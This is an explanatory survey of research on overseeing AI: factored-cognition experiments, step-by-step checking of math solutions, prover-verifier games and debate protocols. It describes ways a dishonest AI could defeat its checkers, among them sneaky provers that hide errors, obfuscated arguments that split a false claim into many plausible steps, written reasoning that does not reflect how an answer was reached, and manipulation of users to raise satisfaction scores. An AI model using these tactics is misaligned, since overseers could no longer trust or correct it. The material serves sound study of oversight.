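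A simpler comparison is more persuasive. If each step is scored by the 25th percentile of its ratings, nine of the 25 false trees contained a step that scored below 25%, compared with only one of the true trees. Judges who saw a single step could sometimes tell that something was wrong with it, but the other 16 false trees had no step that scored so low.

The experiment gives little reason to think the extra layer of subclaims helped. Depth 2 did slightly better than depth 1, but Ought says the results don't show whether the difference is significant. The comparison was also uneven, because judges of the final inference at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims, while depth-1 judges saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations.

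Judges gave widely varying estimates for the same step, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. Ought suspected that the instructions were unclear. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a similar problem in automated reasoning research, where datasets are noisy because there has been no clear protocol for deciding when subclaims establish a claim. Some of the judges' disagreement may therefore come from different standards of proof, and better instructions could reduce it.

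The choice of claims also limits the results, because the experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and wrote claims they thought would suit depth-2 trees. Some participants also judged several steps of the same tree, though Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgements when people reported that they had learned too much.

### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It lists nine false claims that passed, although its precision figure for that setting implies eight. In eight of the nine, judges didn't notice that necessary evidence was missing. Overly complex steps also contributed to eight, so most of these trees had both problems.

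The China tree shows why missing evidence is hard to catch. Each subclaim looks relevant, and a judge has to notice that none of them shows the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review and no sentence in it stated the flaw.

Ought proposed letting rebuttals make claims of their own, with supporting quotations. *ART* (2026) uses a related structure in which supporting and attacking arguments branch from a claim. A language model compares the arguments in pairs, and the results determine the strength of the claim above them. This structure allows objections that no quotation expresses, but because the judge is a model, *ART* doesn't show whether a non-expert would recognize a good objection.

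Explaining the objection helps less when a quotation means something different in context. Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Read alone, these suggest teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes the general pattern as a false claim whose probability is above 0.6 given the quotation alone, but below 0.1 given the full text as well. The evidence that corrects the impression may be scattered across a 5,000-character review, and the rebuttal was limited to 200 characters.

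The steps were short, but their complexity was still a problem. Judges had to weigh quotations against rebuttals and notice small differences in wording, such as whether a film or its political statement was said to be spreading. An expert could split such a step further, but each split adds another judgement that can go wrong.

Twelve true claims failed at the same setting. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these failures, so judges were sometimes right to reject a step even though the root claim was true. In six of the twelve, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review has a paragraph about a decent woman named Ruth who endures a series of petty humiliations. The paragraph as a whole conveys approval of the film, but no single sentence does.

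Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but it had not tested this or its other remedies when it published. Ought's *Factored Cognition* web page lists no later experiment of this kind. The next items listed, from September 2022, are a library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

### How errors build up in long arguments

Suppose judges reject a sound step with probability α and accept a bad one with probability β, and their errors on different steps are independent. Under the weakest-link rule, a sound argument of n steps passes with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. An n-step argument with exactly one bad step passes with probability β(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹.

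When α is 10%, a sound four-step argument passes about 66% of the time and a sound twenty-step argument about 12%. The table also assumes that β is 30%. Its last column gives the α at which 90% of sound arguments would pass.

| Steps | Sound argument passes | Argument with one bad step passes | α needed for 90% of sound arguments to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 22% | 2.6% |
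| 10 | 35% | 12% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Longer bad arguments pass less often, but only because the procedure rejects nearly all long arguments, sound or not. In every row, a sound argument is three times as likely to pass as one with a single bad step. The ratio of the two formulas is (1 − α)/β, which doesn't depend on n. If half of all arguments are sound and the other half have one bad step, an accepted argument is 75% likely to be sound whether it has one step or fifty.

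In Ought's best depth-2 setting, judges accepted 42% of true claims in trees with about 4.2 steps. If their errors were independent, they rejected about 19% of the steps. At that rate, they would accept fewer than 2% of true claims with twenty-step arguments.

One response is to lower the threshold, but this lets more bad steps through. Suppose the judges' estimates for sound and bad steps follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that α is 10% and β is 30%. Lowering the threshold until 90% of sound twenty-step arguments pass would raise β to about 77%, and about 70% of twenty-step arguments with one bad step would then pass.

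Adding judges would work better if their mistakes were independent. Averaging the estimates of about three times as many people per step would then bring α down to the required 0.5% without raising β. But if everyone overlooks the same missing evidence, as seems to have happened in most of Ought's false positives, the average of a larger group will be wrong too.

The judges' verdicts show which step failed, so an honest arguer can repair a rejected argument and try again, which makes a high α less harmful. But a dishonest arguer can also try again. If each new wording of a bad step has an independent 30% chance of passing, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three attempts will pass.

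The weakest-link rule also doesn't account for small doubts adding up. If a conclusion depends on five independent steps, each 80% likely to hold, every step passes a 50% threshold, but there is only a 33% chance that all five hold. An arguer can therefore hide a weak case in a long series of plausible steps. This problem later appeared in experiments on debate.

### Which problems can people divide?

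Ought's experiment divided only the work of checking. An expert who had read the whole review still decided how to split the argument. In his 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*, Stuhlmüller had described a more ambitious idea in which people also divide the work of finding an answer. Each person spends perhaps 15 minutes on a question and can send subquestions to others, who see only what the sender passes on. The sender can include a pointer to something large, such as a book, without having to read it all.

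Long multiplication can be split perfectly among people, who multiply smaller numbers separately and add up the results. Stuhlmüller pointed out that the same arrangement can carry out any algorithm, so it fails on a problem only when people working in short stretches can't come up with the right one. He was fairly optimistic about causal reasoning, where he could imagine steps that each make sense on their own and simplify the problem a little.

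He expected an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook to be harder to divide. A reader who gets that far has developed concepts and habits by solving easier exercises, and nobody can do that in 15 minutes. Judging whether a politician's statement is true may be hard to divide for a similar reason, since people weigh the evidence by gradually adjusting an impression they can't fully put into words. In later notes on the talk, Stuhlmüller admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples. The examples showed people dividing particular problems, but going far beyond human ability would require general methods of learning and reasoning, which are probably harder to get right.

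Ordinary work also gives reasons for doubt. Engineers on the same project constantly explain things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and only someone who understands both will see it. Replacing ten of these engineers with a hundred people who each have a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project. Factories do divide work successfully, but a general method of oversight would need a good way to divide almost every problem it is used on, including ones nobody has divided before.

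Ought's own attempt to divide problem-solving went poorly. In late 2018, it had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical puzzles that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each player had ten minutes before handing over their notes and code. In 48 hours of total work, they solved four of the 40 puzzles they started. One chain reached 41 people without anyone fixing a one-line bug. Still, the players had little practice, and at most five people worked on 15 of the puzzles. Players could also see the whole problem, so the relay tested short working time more than isolation.

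Defenders of decomposition reply that human organisations suffer from conflicting interests, which copies of one AI might not have. Developers could also design one elaborate system for working together and give it to every copy. This would make coordination somewhat easier, but small companies whose staff want the same thing still struggle to coordinate, because learning what matters in someone else's part of the work takes effort. And a persuasive mistake may be more likely than a dull correct answer to get passed up a tree of questions, even if everyone means well. Neither side has much experimental evidence, and most of the argument rests on analogies with human institutions.

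The film reviews provide more direct evidence about checking, and Ought's notation suggests a test for whether a step can be judged on its own. Once a judge has the evidence q, the rest of the source t should barely change the verdict, so P(S | q, t) should be close to P(S | q). The two are equal in multiplication but can be far apart in a review full of irony. Written mathematics should be closer to multiplication, which makes it well suited to labeling solutions step by step.

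An overseer can't apply this test alone, because only someone who knows t can tell whether it would change the verdict. If the overseer doesn't know t, the AI whose work is under review may choose what to quote and where to divide the argument. The judges then depend on a rebuttal to learn what the AI left out.

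## Checking mathematical solutions step by step

A written solution to a mathematics problem normally contains everything a judge needs to check it, unlike the quotations in the film review experiment. Researchers have tried training some models to score each step and others to write solutions that are easier to check.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Developers can reward a model for its final answer alone, which is called outcome supervision, or give feedback on every step of its solution, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision needs little human work when there is an answer key, because a program can compare the answers. But it gives the same reward to a sound solution and to one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

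*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model reaching the right answer through a false step. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and answered 12.

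The researchers, who worked at DeepMind, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For each problem the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a scoring model selected one. The figures are percentages:

| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
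|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

The model that learned from final answers got nearly as many answers right as the one that imitated human solutions, but more of its right answers rested on bad steps. Using a scorer to select solutions reduced both wrong answers and right answers that rested on bad steps. Surprisingly, a scorer trained on final answers did about as well as one trained on step labels. Its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer.

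They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can improve the measured result. For instance, an assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might manipulate its users into reporting higher satisfaction. If people instead judge each action on its merits, training doesn't reward the assistant for the higher satisfaction that manipulation later produces. But the people giving this feedback have to understand each action. Judging the decisions behind a computer chip's layout, for example, takes detailed expert knowledge, even though anyone can measure how much power the chip uses.

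### Training a model to score steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels at OpenAI, using a harder set of problems, MATH. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. They marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

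Lightman and colleagues published a model's solution to the problem of finding the average test score in a class of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. The table shortens the model's steps, and its labels illustrate the definitions but are not the labellers' own marks.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the scores and divide by the number of students. | Positive | This is the right method. |
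| The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2. | Positive | The expression is correct and needed. |
| The distributive property can simplify this. | Neutral | This is true, but the sum is already easy to calculate. |
| It equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100. | Negative | One of the two 100s has become an 80. |
| The total is 2,500, so the average is 83.33. | None | Labelling has already stopped. |

The correct total is 2,520 and the average is 84. Outcome supervision would mark the whole solution wrong, leaving the scorer to work out where the mistake was. The step labels show where it was and that the first three steps were sound.

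After training on such labels, the scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution, counting neutral steps as correct. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, and lowering one step to 30% reduces the score to 25%. Twenty steps at 98% each give only 67%, so the method slightly penalizes long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead, much like Ought's weakest-link rule, made little difference.

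To test the scorer, the researchers had the model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. With 1,860 attempts per problem, this method answered 78.2% of 500 test problems correctly. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, with 100 attempts at each. The scorer trained on steps chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The gain over answer-only training was nearly 18 points in calculus but only four in competition mathematics.

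The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues had mostly given their labellers wrong solutions that earlier versions of the step scorer rated highly, while the answer-trained scorer learned from a random sample at least ten times larger. They then ran a smaller experiment in which both scorers trained on the same solutions. The scorer trained on step labels did better at every amount of data, although the large step scorer, rather than people, supplied those labels.

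The scorer also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model wrote that there are five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, because there are five colours, and the scorer accepted this. But after Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the matching colour, so there are ten ways, and the probability is 1/3 instead of 1/6.

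A model trained to get high scores could learn to produce plausible errors like this one. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step scorers are opaque and can be gamed, and proposes replacing them with fixed program checks. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) says that existing scorers typically fail to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

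### Who can label the steps?

The labellers in both experiments had help that an overseer would lack on a new problem. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. About 86% of the solutions in the OpenAI data ended in a wrong answer, so those labellers usually knew there was a mistake to find.

Even with this help, many people could not do the work. Uesato and colleagues asked 91 candidates to find the first major mistake in each of four solutions to grade-school problems. Only 21 got at least three right, and the researchers later discarded the training labels from four of those 21, who disagreed too often with other labellers. Lightman and colleagues admitted only people whose labels matched the researchers' at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

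The people who passed were good at locating errors in the training data, which came from problems the model tended to get wrong. They agreed on the first incorrect step 92% of the time. When the final answer was right, they often disagreed about whether there was an error. Among 200 solutions with right answers that the scorer trained on step labels had selected, at least one of two raters found a mistake in 13, but both found one in only a single solution. Labellers know to keep looking for a mistake when they see that the final answer is wrong, but an overseer without an answer key doesn't have that signal.

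For advanced mathematics, researchers hire specialists. *Hard2Verify* (2025) used 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had reference solutions and could consult the internet, mathematical software and language models. Grading one AI-written solution still took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing the grades took another 63. Each solution went through three rounds of review.

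Nobody seems to have tested directly how well people who don't know the relevant mathematics would label such solutions. The screening results for school mathematics suggest they would do badly. Dividing a proof into steps gives a person less to judge at once, but they still need to know what the terms mean and whether a theorem applies.

AI assistance might help, though the labels would then depend partly on the assistant. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) shows its annotators a model's guess at the first wrong step but instructs them not to trust it by default. That instruction may not be enough, since participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study accepted most of a model's errors even though they knew it was sometimes wrong.

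*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) compared human judgements with eight votes from an AI checker on each of 600 proof items. The procedure accepted an item only if all eight votes found no error, and its verdict matched the human one 85.9% of the time. People still found a substantive error in 7.5% of the items that passed all eight votes, and in 30.2% of those that passed seven of the eight. The votes could therefore help people decide which items to check first.

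### What formal proof checkers leave to people

Programs can also produce step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an earlier method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the continuations reach the correct answer. This method needs no human labellers but still requires an answer key. It could also reward the line about "2 days in a day", because continuations from there may well reach 12.

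A formal proof checker uses a small program to confirm that every line of a proof follows logically. A person or an AI first writes the proof in a language with exact rules. To prove that "if A, then B implies A", for example, one assumes A, then assumes B, repeats A from the first line, and concludes that B implies A. Each line names the rule and the earlier lines it uses, so the program can check it without mathematical judgement. *LeanPRM* uses labels from Lean, a widely used checker, to train a model that scores proofs written in ordinary language.

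The program checks only the statement it receives. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that for every whole number there is a larger prime. If the formal version is only that some whole number has a larger prime, the checker will accept the trivial proof that 2 is a prime larger than 1. Definitions can cause the same problem less visibly. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), so a familiar-looking formula may not mean what a reader expects. If the assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them.

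This problem now arises with AI-generated research. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten results that OpenAI had published, some with formal proofs, and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main results. But it notes that a proof checker establishes only the statements encoded for it, so a proof of a related formal statement doesn't settle every published claim. Some gaps in the ordinary-language proofs also remained open, and people had not independently reconstructed every argument.

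Formal checking can still spare an overseer weeks of reading, because they only need to check the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. It helps most when the overseer understands the subject but lacks the time or skill to follow the argument. Someone who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether the definitions are right, and would have to ask a specialist or trust the AI's translation.

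### Training solutions to be easier to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier for people to judge. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its writing eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

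Their alternative uses a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. In each round, the verifier first learns to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and earlier rounds. The researchers then train the prover in two randomly assigned roles. They reward a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convince it.

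The prover's reward depends on how its solutions to the same problem compare. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, which average zero, and only the first and third are correct. In the helpful role, the prover gets 3 for the first solution and −1 for the second, which is convincing but wrong. In the sneaky role, it gets −3 for the first and 1 for the second. The two below-average solutions get −1 in either role. The prover therefore gets a positive reward only when a solution scores above average and is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role.

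The sneaky solutions become training examples for the next verifier, so a trick that worked once tends to stop working. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution set up the right multiplication but gave 5 × 9 as 36. A later one had correct arithmetic but multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, an error the reader can catch only by going back to the question.

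A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, while one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they had not tuned every setting.

In the human test, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without paper or a calculator, and weren't told whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. As training progressed, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those from the original model, which wrote clearly but made more mistakes. The helpful prover's gain in correct answers was about half that from answer-only training. Kirchner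 and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax, the accuracy lost by making solutions easier to check.

The 45-second limit makes it hard to tell whether people found some solutions easier to check because they were clearer or because they were shorter. Answer-only training made solutions longer, and a reader who runs out of time may misjudge a long solution even if every line is clear. The contractors could presumably have checked grade-school arithmetic with a few more minutes, so the experiment tests the effect of limited time more than limited expertise. Training also required a known correct answer for every problem.

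The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution and caught fewer errors in solutions from later training rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. If this finding is right, the same training that makes honest solutions easier to check also produces a model that is better at hiding mistakes from people. The main human study did not include the misleading solutions, so it can't show how well people would catch the errors in them.

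*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the loss of accuracy. Developers first train a solver only to get correct answers, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working so that it is easy to check. A faithful translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning and answer. A sneaky translator, which has the correct answer, tries to get the verifier to accept a different one.

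### Written steps and the model's own reasoning

Checking every step can confirm that the answer follows from the steps, but not that the model found it that way. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning may take place in its internal calculations and not in the text. In one of their examples, a model had to work out how much water a boat takes on over 80 feet at 0.2 litres per foot. It wrote that 80 × 0.2 is 1.6, repeated that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gave a final answer of 16. That answer is correct, but it can't have come from the conclusion written just before it.

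A reader can spot this mismatch only because the text contradicts itself. If a model reached an answer first and then generated a valid argument for it, the solution would look the same as one in which the argument came first. Researchers can investigate this by changing a written step to see whether the answer changes, or by putting a hint in the question to see whether the solution mentions using it. The boat example comes from a 2022 model, and a single case cannot show how often current models do the same.

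For a single mathematical claim, it may not matter whether the written steps show how the model found its answer, since a valid proof is valid either way. It matters when an overseer checks some solutions to decide whether to trust the rest. A series of sound solutions is evidence that the model's method works if the written steps produced the answers, but otherwise the overseer has learned much less about how the model will do on unchecked problems. The risk is greater with advice, because every reason the model gives may be true while the one that determined its recommendation is missing.

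Rewarding a model for readable steps could make this worse. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on a model's written reasoning may teach the model to hide its intentions. This is one reason they suggested leaving the reasoning alone and training a separate model to translate it. The overseer could then check a clear argument, but that second model would have written it after the answer was fixed.

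## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate relies on an opponent who can find the bad step in an argument and show it to the judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by splitting a false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step is false, but neither the judge nor an expert opponent can tell which. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

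### Splitting a false claim

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a method that uses formal logic, where "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is about 50% likely to be true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two steps is false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one.

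The debater then splits both steps in the same way, using two more claims, B and C, that are each about 50% likely to be true. This gives four steps, of which only one is false:

| If A is | and | the false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B implies A |
| false | B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

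Each further round doubles the number of steps and still leaves one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, and any given step is 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 973 to have a 95% chance. An opponent who guesses at each split which half contains the false step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

The opponent may be sure that F is false, yet can tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest opponent can make the same complaint about a long, sound argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, a few steps that hold up, and two debaters who disagree about whether there is a mistake elsewhere.

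Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. They don't think this trick would work, because the opponent could explain that factoring is far harder than checking a proof that the number isn't prime. They are more worried about cases where the honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

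### The physics debates

The researchers encountered such arguments in debates between people about physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The judges knew little physics. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so later judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. They also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, to ensure the debate questions would be hard for them.

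The researchers kept changing the rules to stop dishonest debaters from winning in other ways. To prevent evasion, they had the debaters break the question into smaller ones, then pursue one disagreement at a time, with the last round deciding the winner. To stop debaters from changing what their words meant, they introduced cross-examination. If the debater was an AI, its opponent could question a saved copy that had not seen the later rounds. A person can't be copied, so for human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

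Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to details, so it does much less against an obfuscated argument, whose steps can all be precise and nearly all true. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and that the only easy way to find the flaw was to look at every step.

Honest arguments were also long. The researchers laid out two of them as trees, and each already had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. Where the honest and dishonest answers finally differed, the largest gap was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

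This is a demonstration by people who were trying to build misleading arguments, and it doesn't show how often judges fall for them. The team had not systematically asked other physicists to look for the flaws, so some may be easier to find than the team thought. But an AI might be better than a person at building such arguments.

An honest debater could argue that the opponent's whole approach is suspicious, but an expert's distrust may come from seeing similar approaches go wrong on many past problems, and a judge without that experience cannot check the intuition. Both debaters could instead write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano say this works only when the full argument is short enough to write down in terms the judge understands. They concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough for random checks to find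 a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it had many flaws.

### The 2018 result and its perfect players

This was a setback because the original theory had implied that debate could do much more. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared debate to a game in which the judge sees only one line of play. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within ten moves, counting both players' moves, and each position allows 30 moves. There are about 590 trillion possible games, far too many for anyone to check. In a debate, one AI answers yes and plays White, while the other answers no and plays Black. If both play perfectly, White will win only if a forced win exists, so the judge just has to confirm that the ten moves are legal and see who won.

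In complexity theory, a judge with limited time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. According to Barnes and Christiano, their cross-examination rule extended this result to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the game, this means each player always finds the best move. In a debate about an obfuscated argument, it means the honest side always knows which half contains the flaw. Real AIs have limited computing power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's own concepts would let it work through arguments too large to write out. After the physics debates, they called this hope overly optimistic. They think that when debaters have limited computing power,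 judges can essentially trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' own computing resources.

### Making both sides follow the same procedure

One way to stop a dishonest debater from choosing a confusing argument is to fix the form of the argument in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). Zhang and colleagues describe their method as turning the task into a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgement.

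Suppose a company wants to know how many of 10,000 customer letters threaten legal action. The agreed procedure is to go through the letters in order, ask whether a human reader would call each one a threat, and count the yeses. One AI predicts the reader's answers and submits a record with a running total. A second AI runs the same procedure and points to the first entry where its record differs. The judge then reads that one letter, or checks that one addition, and the AI that got it wrong loses.

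A dishonest AI gains nothing here from extra computing power, because it can't choose how to divide the question. If it reports a false total, there must be a first wrong entry, and an honest opponent can find it by doing the same 10,000 steps. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest AI does only about as much work as the task itself requires, and the judge does very little.

For the protocol to work, people must be able to write the task as a procedure that the honest AI can complete in a reasonable time, and the AI must be able to predict or obtain the human judgements the procedure uses. The proof treats those judgements as the definition of a correct answer, so if people consistently misread polite threats, the protocol will reproduce their mistake. When people's answers vary at random, small changes in how likely they are to say yes must also not affect the final answer much.

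Many expert judgements aren't based on such a procedure. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can justifiably be 90% confident in an answer without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument a layperson could check at every step. Doubly-efficient debate guarantees a good outcome where a suitable procedure exists, but a model that answers from patterns in its training data may not have one.

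### Estimating which steps are true

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the AI divide the question freely again, but no longer require its opponent to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, supports a claim with subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then says whether his estimates are too high or too low. The debate continues on a subclaim, which she divides further until a person can judge what is left.

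In the argument with 1,024 steps and one unknown flaw, Bob can give every step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. Under a simplified scoring rule, Alice can bet that one of these estimates is too low, winning 1/1,024 of a point if the step is true and losing 1,023/1,024 of a point if it is false. Her expected gain is (1,023/1,024 × 1/1,024) − (1/1,024 × 1,023/1,024) = 0, so she can't beat Bob's estimates unless she knows something about where the flaw is. His estimates don't support her conclusion because they imply one false step on average, so Bob can resist the argument without finding the flaw.

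But suppose all 1,024 steps are true and Alice knows it. A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates, and each would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. The judge would have to detect that difference to see that Alice was right, much as the physics judges had to be more than 99% confident.

The theorem therefore assumes that Alice has a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays about as probable when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. A chain of 1,024 independent steps is unstable. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each step is only 99.9% likely, the probability that they all hold falls to 36%. If the conclusion requires only half of 1,024 independent pieces of evidence to be right, the same change makes practically no difference. Stable arguments resemble Barnes and Christiano's category of arguments that stay correct unless they have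 many flaws.

The paper proves that, given stability, an honest debater can win using computation comparable to its opponent's. This removes the main advantage of obfuscation, which was that the dishonest side could use little computation to set a problem its opponent could not solve. But some true claims will lose because the only available argument for them is a fragile chain of reasoning.

Irving also requires that Alice know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Without this condition, he explains, one could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always contains plenty of independent evidence and so yields a stable argument, whether or not Alice could work out the answers. The theorem doesn't show how many of the questions people care about have arguments that are both stable and within an AI's ability. If few do, the protocol will be safe but will often reject correct answers.

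A practical case for debate would need more than this theorem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, May 2025) lists a solution to obfuscated arguments as one of four ingredients for making training reward the behaviour developers intend. The other three are debate, guarantees that training explores widely enough, and good human input.

### Ten checks by a fallible person

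Zhang and colleagues drop the opposing debater. One AI makes a claim, and a person runs a series of checks on it, asking the AI for details. They also drop the assumption that human judgements are correct by definition, and their guarantee accounts for mistakes the person may make in carrying out the checks.

The chance that a false claim passes every round depends on two bounds for each round. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out properly. The execution bound, c, is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly. Suppose q is 60% and c is 95%. A check carried out properly then catches a false claim at least 40% of the time, so the probability of catching it in each round is at least 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the probability that it passes is at most 0.62. Over ten rounds, the bound is 0.62¹⁰,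 or about 0.8%.

A true claim can fail if the AI answers inadequately, perhaps by citing the wrong record, or if the person makes a mistake. If the AI answers adequately at least 99% of the time, a true claim has a probability of at least 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 of passing each round. Over ten rounds, this minimum falls to 0.9405¹⁰, or about 54%.

| Checks required | A false claim passes all, at most | A true claim passes all, at least |
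|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 94% |
| 5 | 9% | 74% |
| 7 | 3.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 54% |

The table is pessimistic in both columns because it assumes that every human mistake leads to accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Even so, requiring more checks makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. To accept at least 90% of true claims after ten checks, the person could make a mistake in only about one check in 2,000, compared with about one in 200 with seven checks.

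The person doesn't need to fix the number of checks in advance. They start with an evidence score of 1 and divide it by 0.62 after each pass. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%, they accept the claim when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. The score is 17.6 after six passes and 28.4 after seven, so the person accepts after seven. They reject the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

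The bounds must hold after every possible dialogue because the AI's answers can influence what happens next. Suppose a false claim passes 60% of the time on average, but 95% of the time after the AI has steered the conversation to a topic the person finds confusing. An AI that always did this would raise the ten-round bound from 0.8% to 61%. The execution bound must likewise cover a tired reviewer reading the most confusing answer the AI could give. If both bounds hold whatever has happened so far, the person can multiply them across rounds even though the rounds affect one another.

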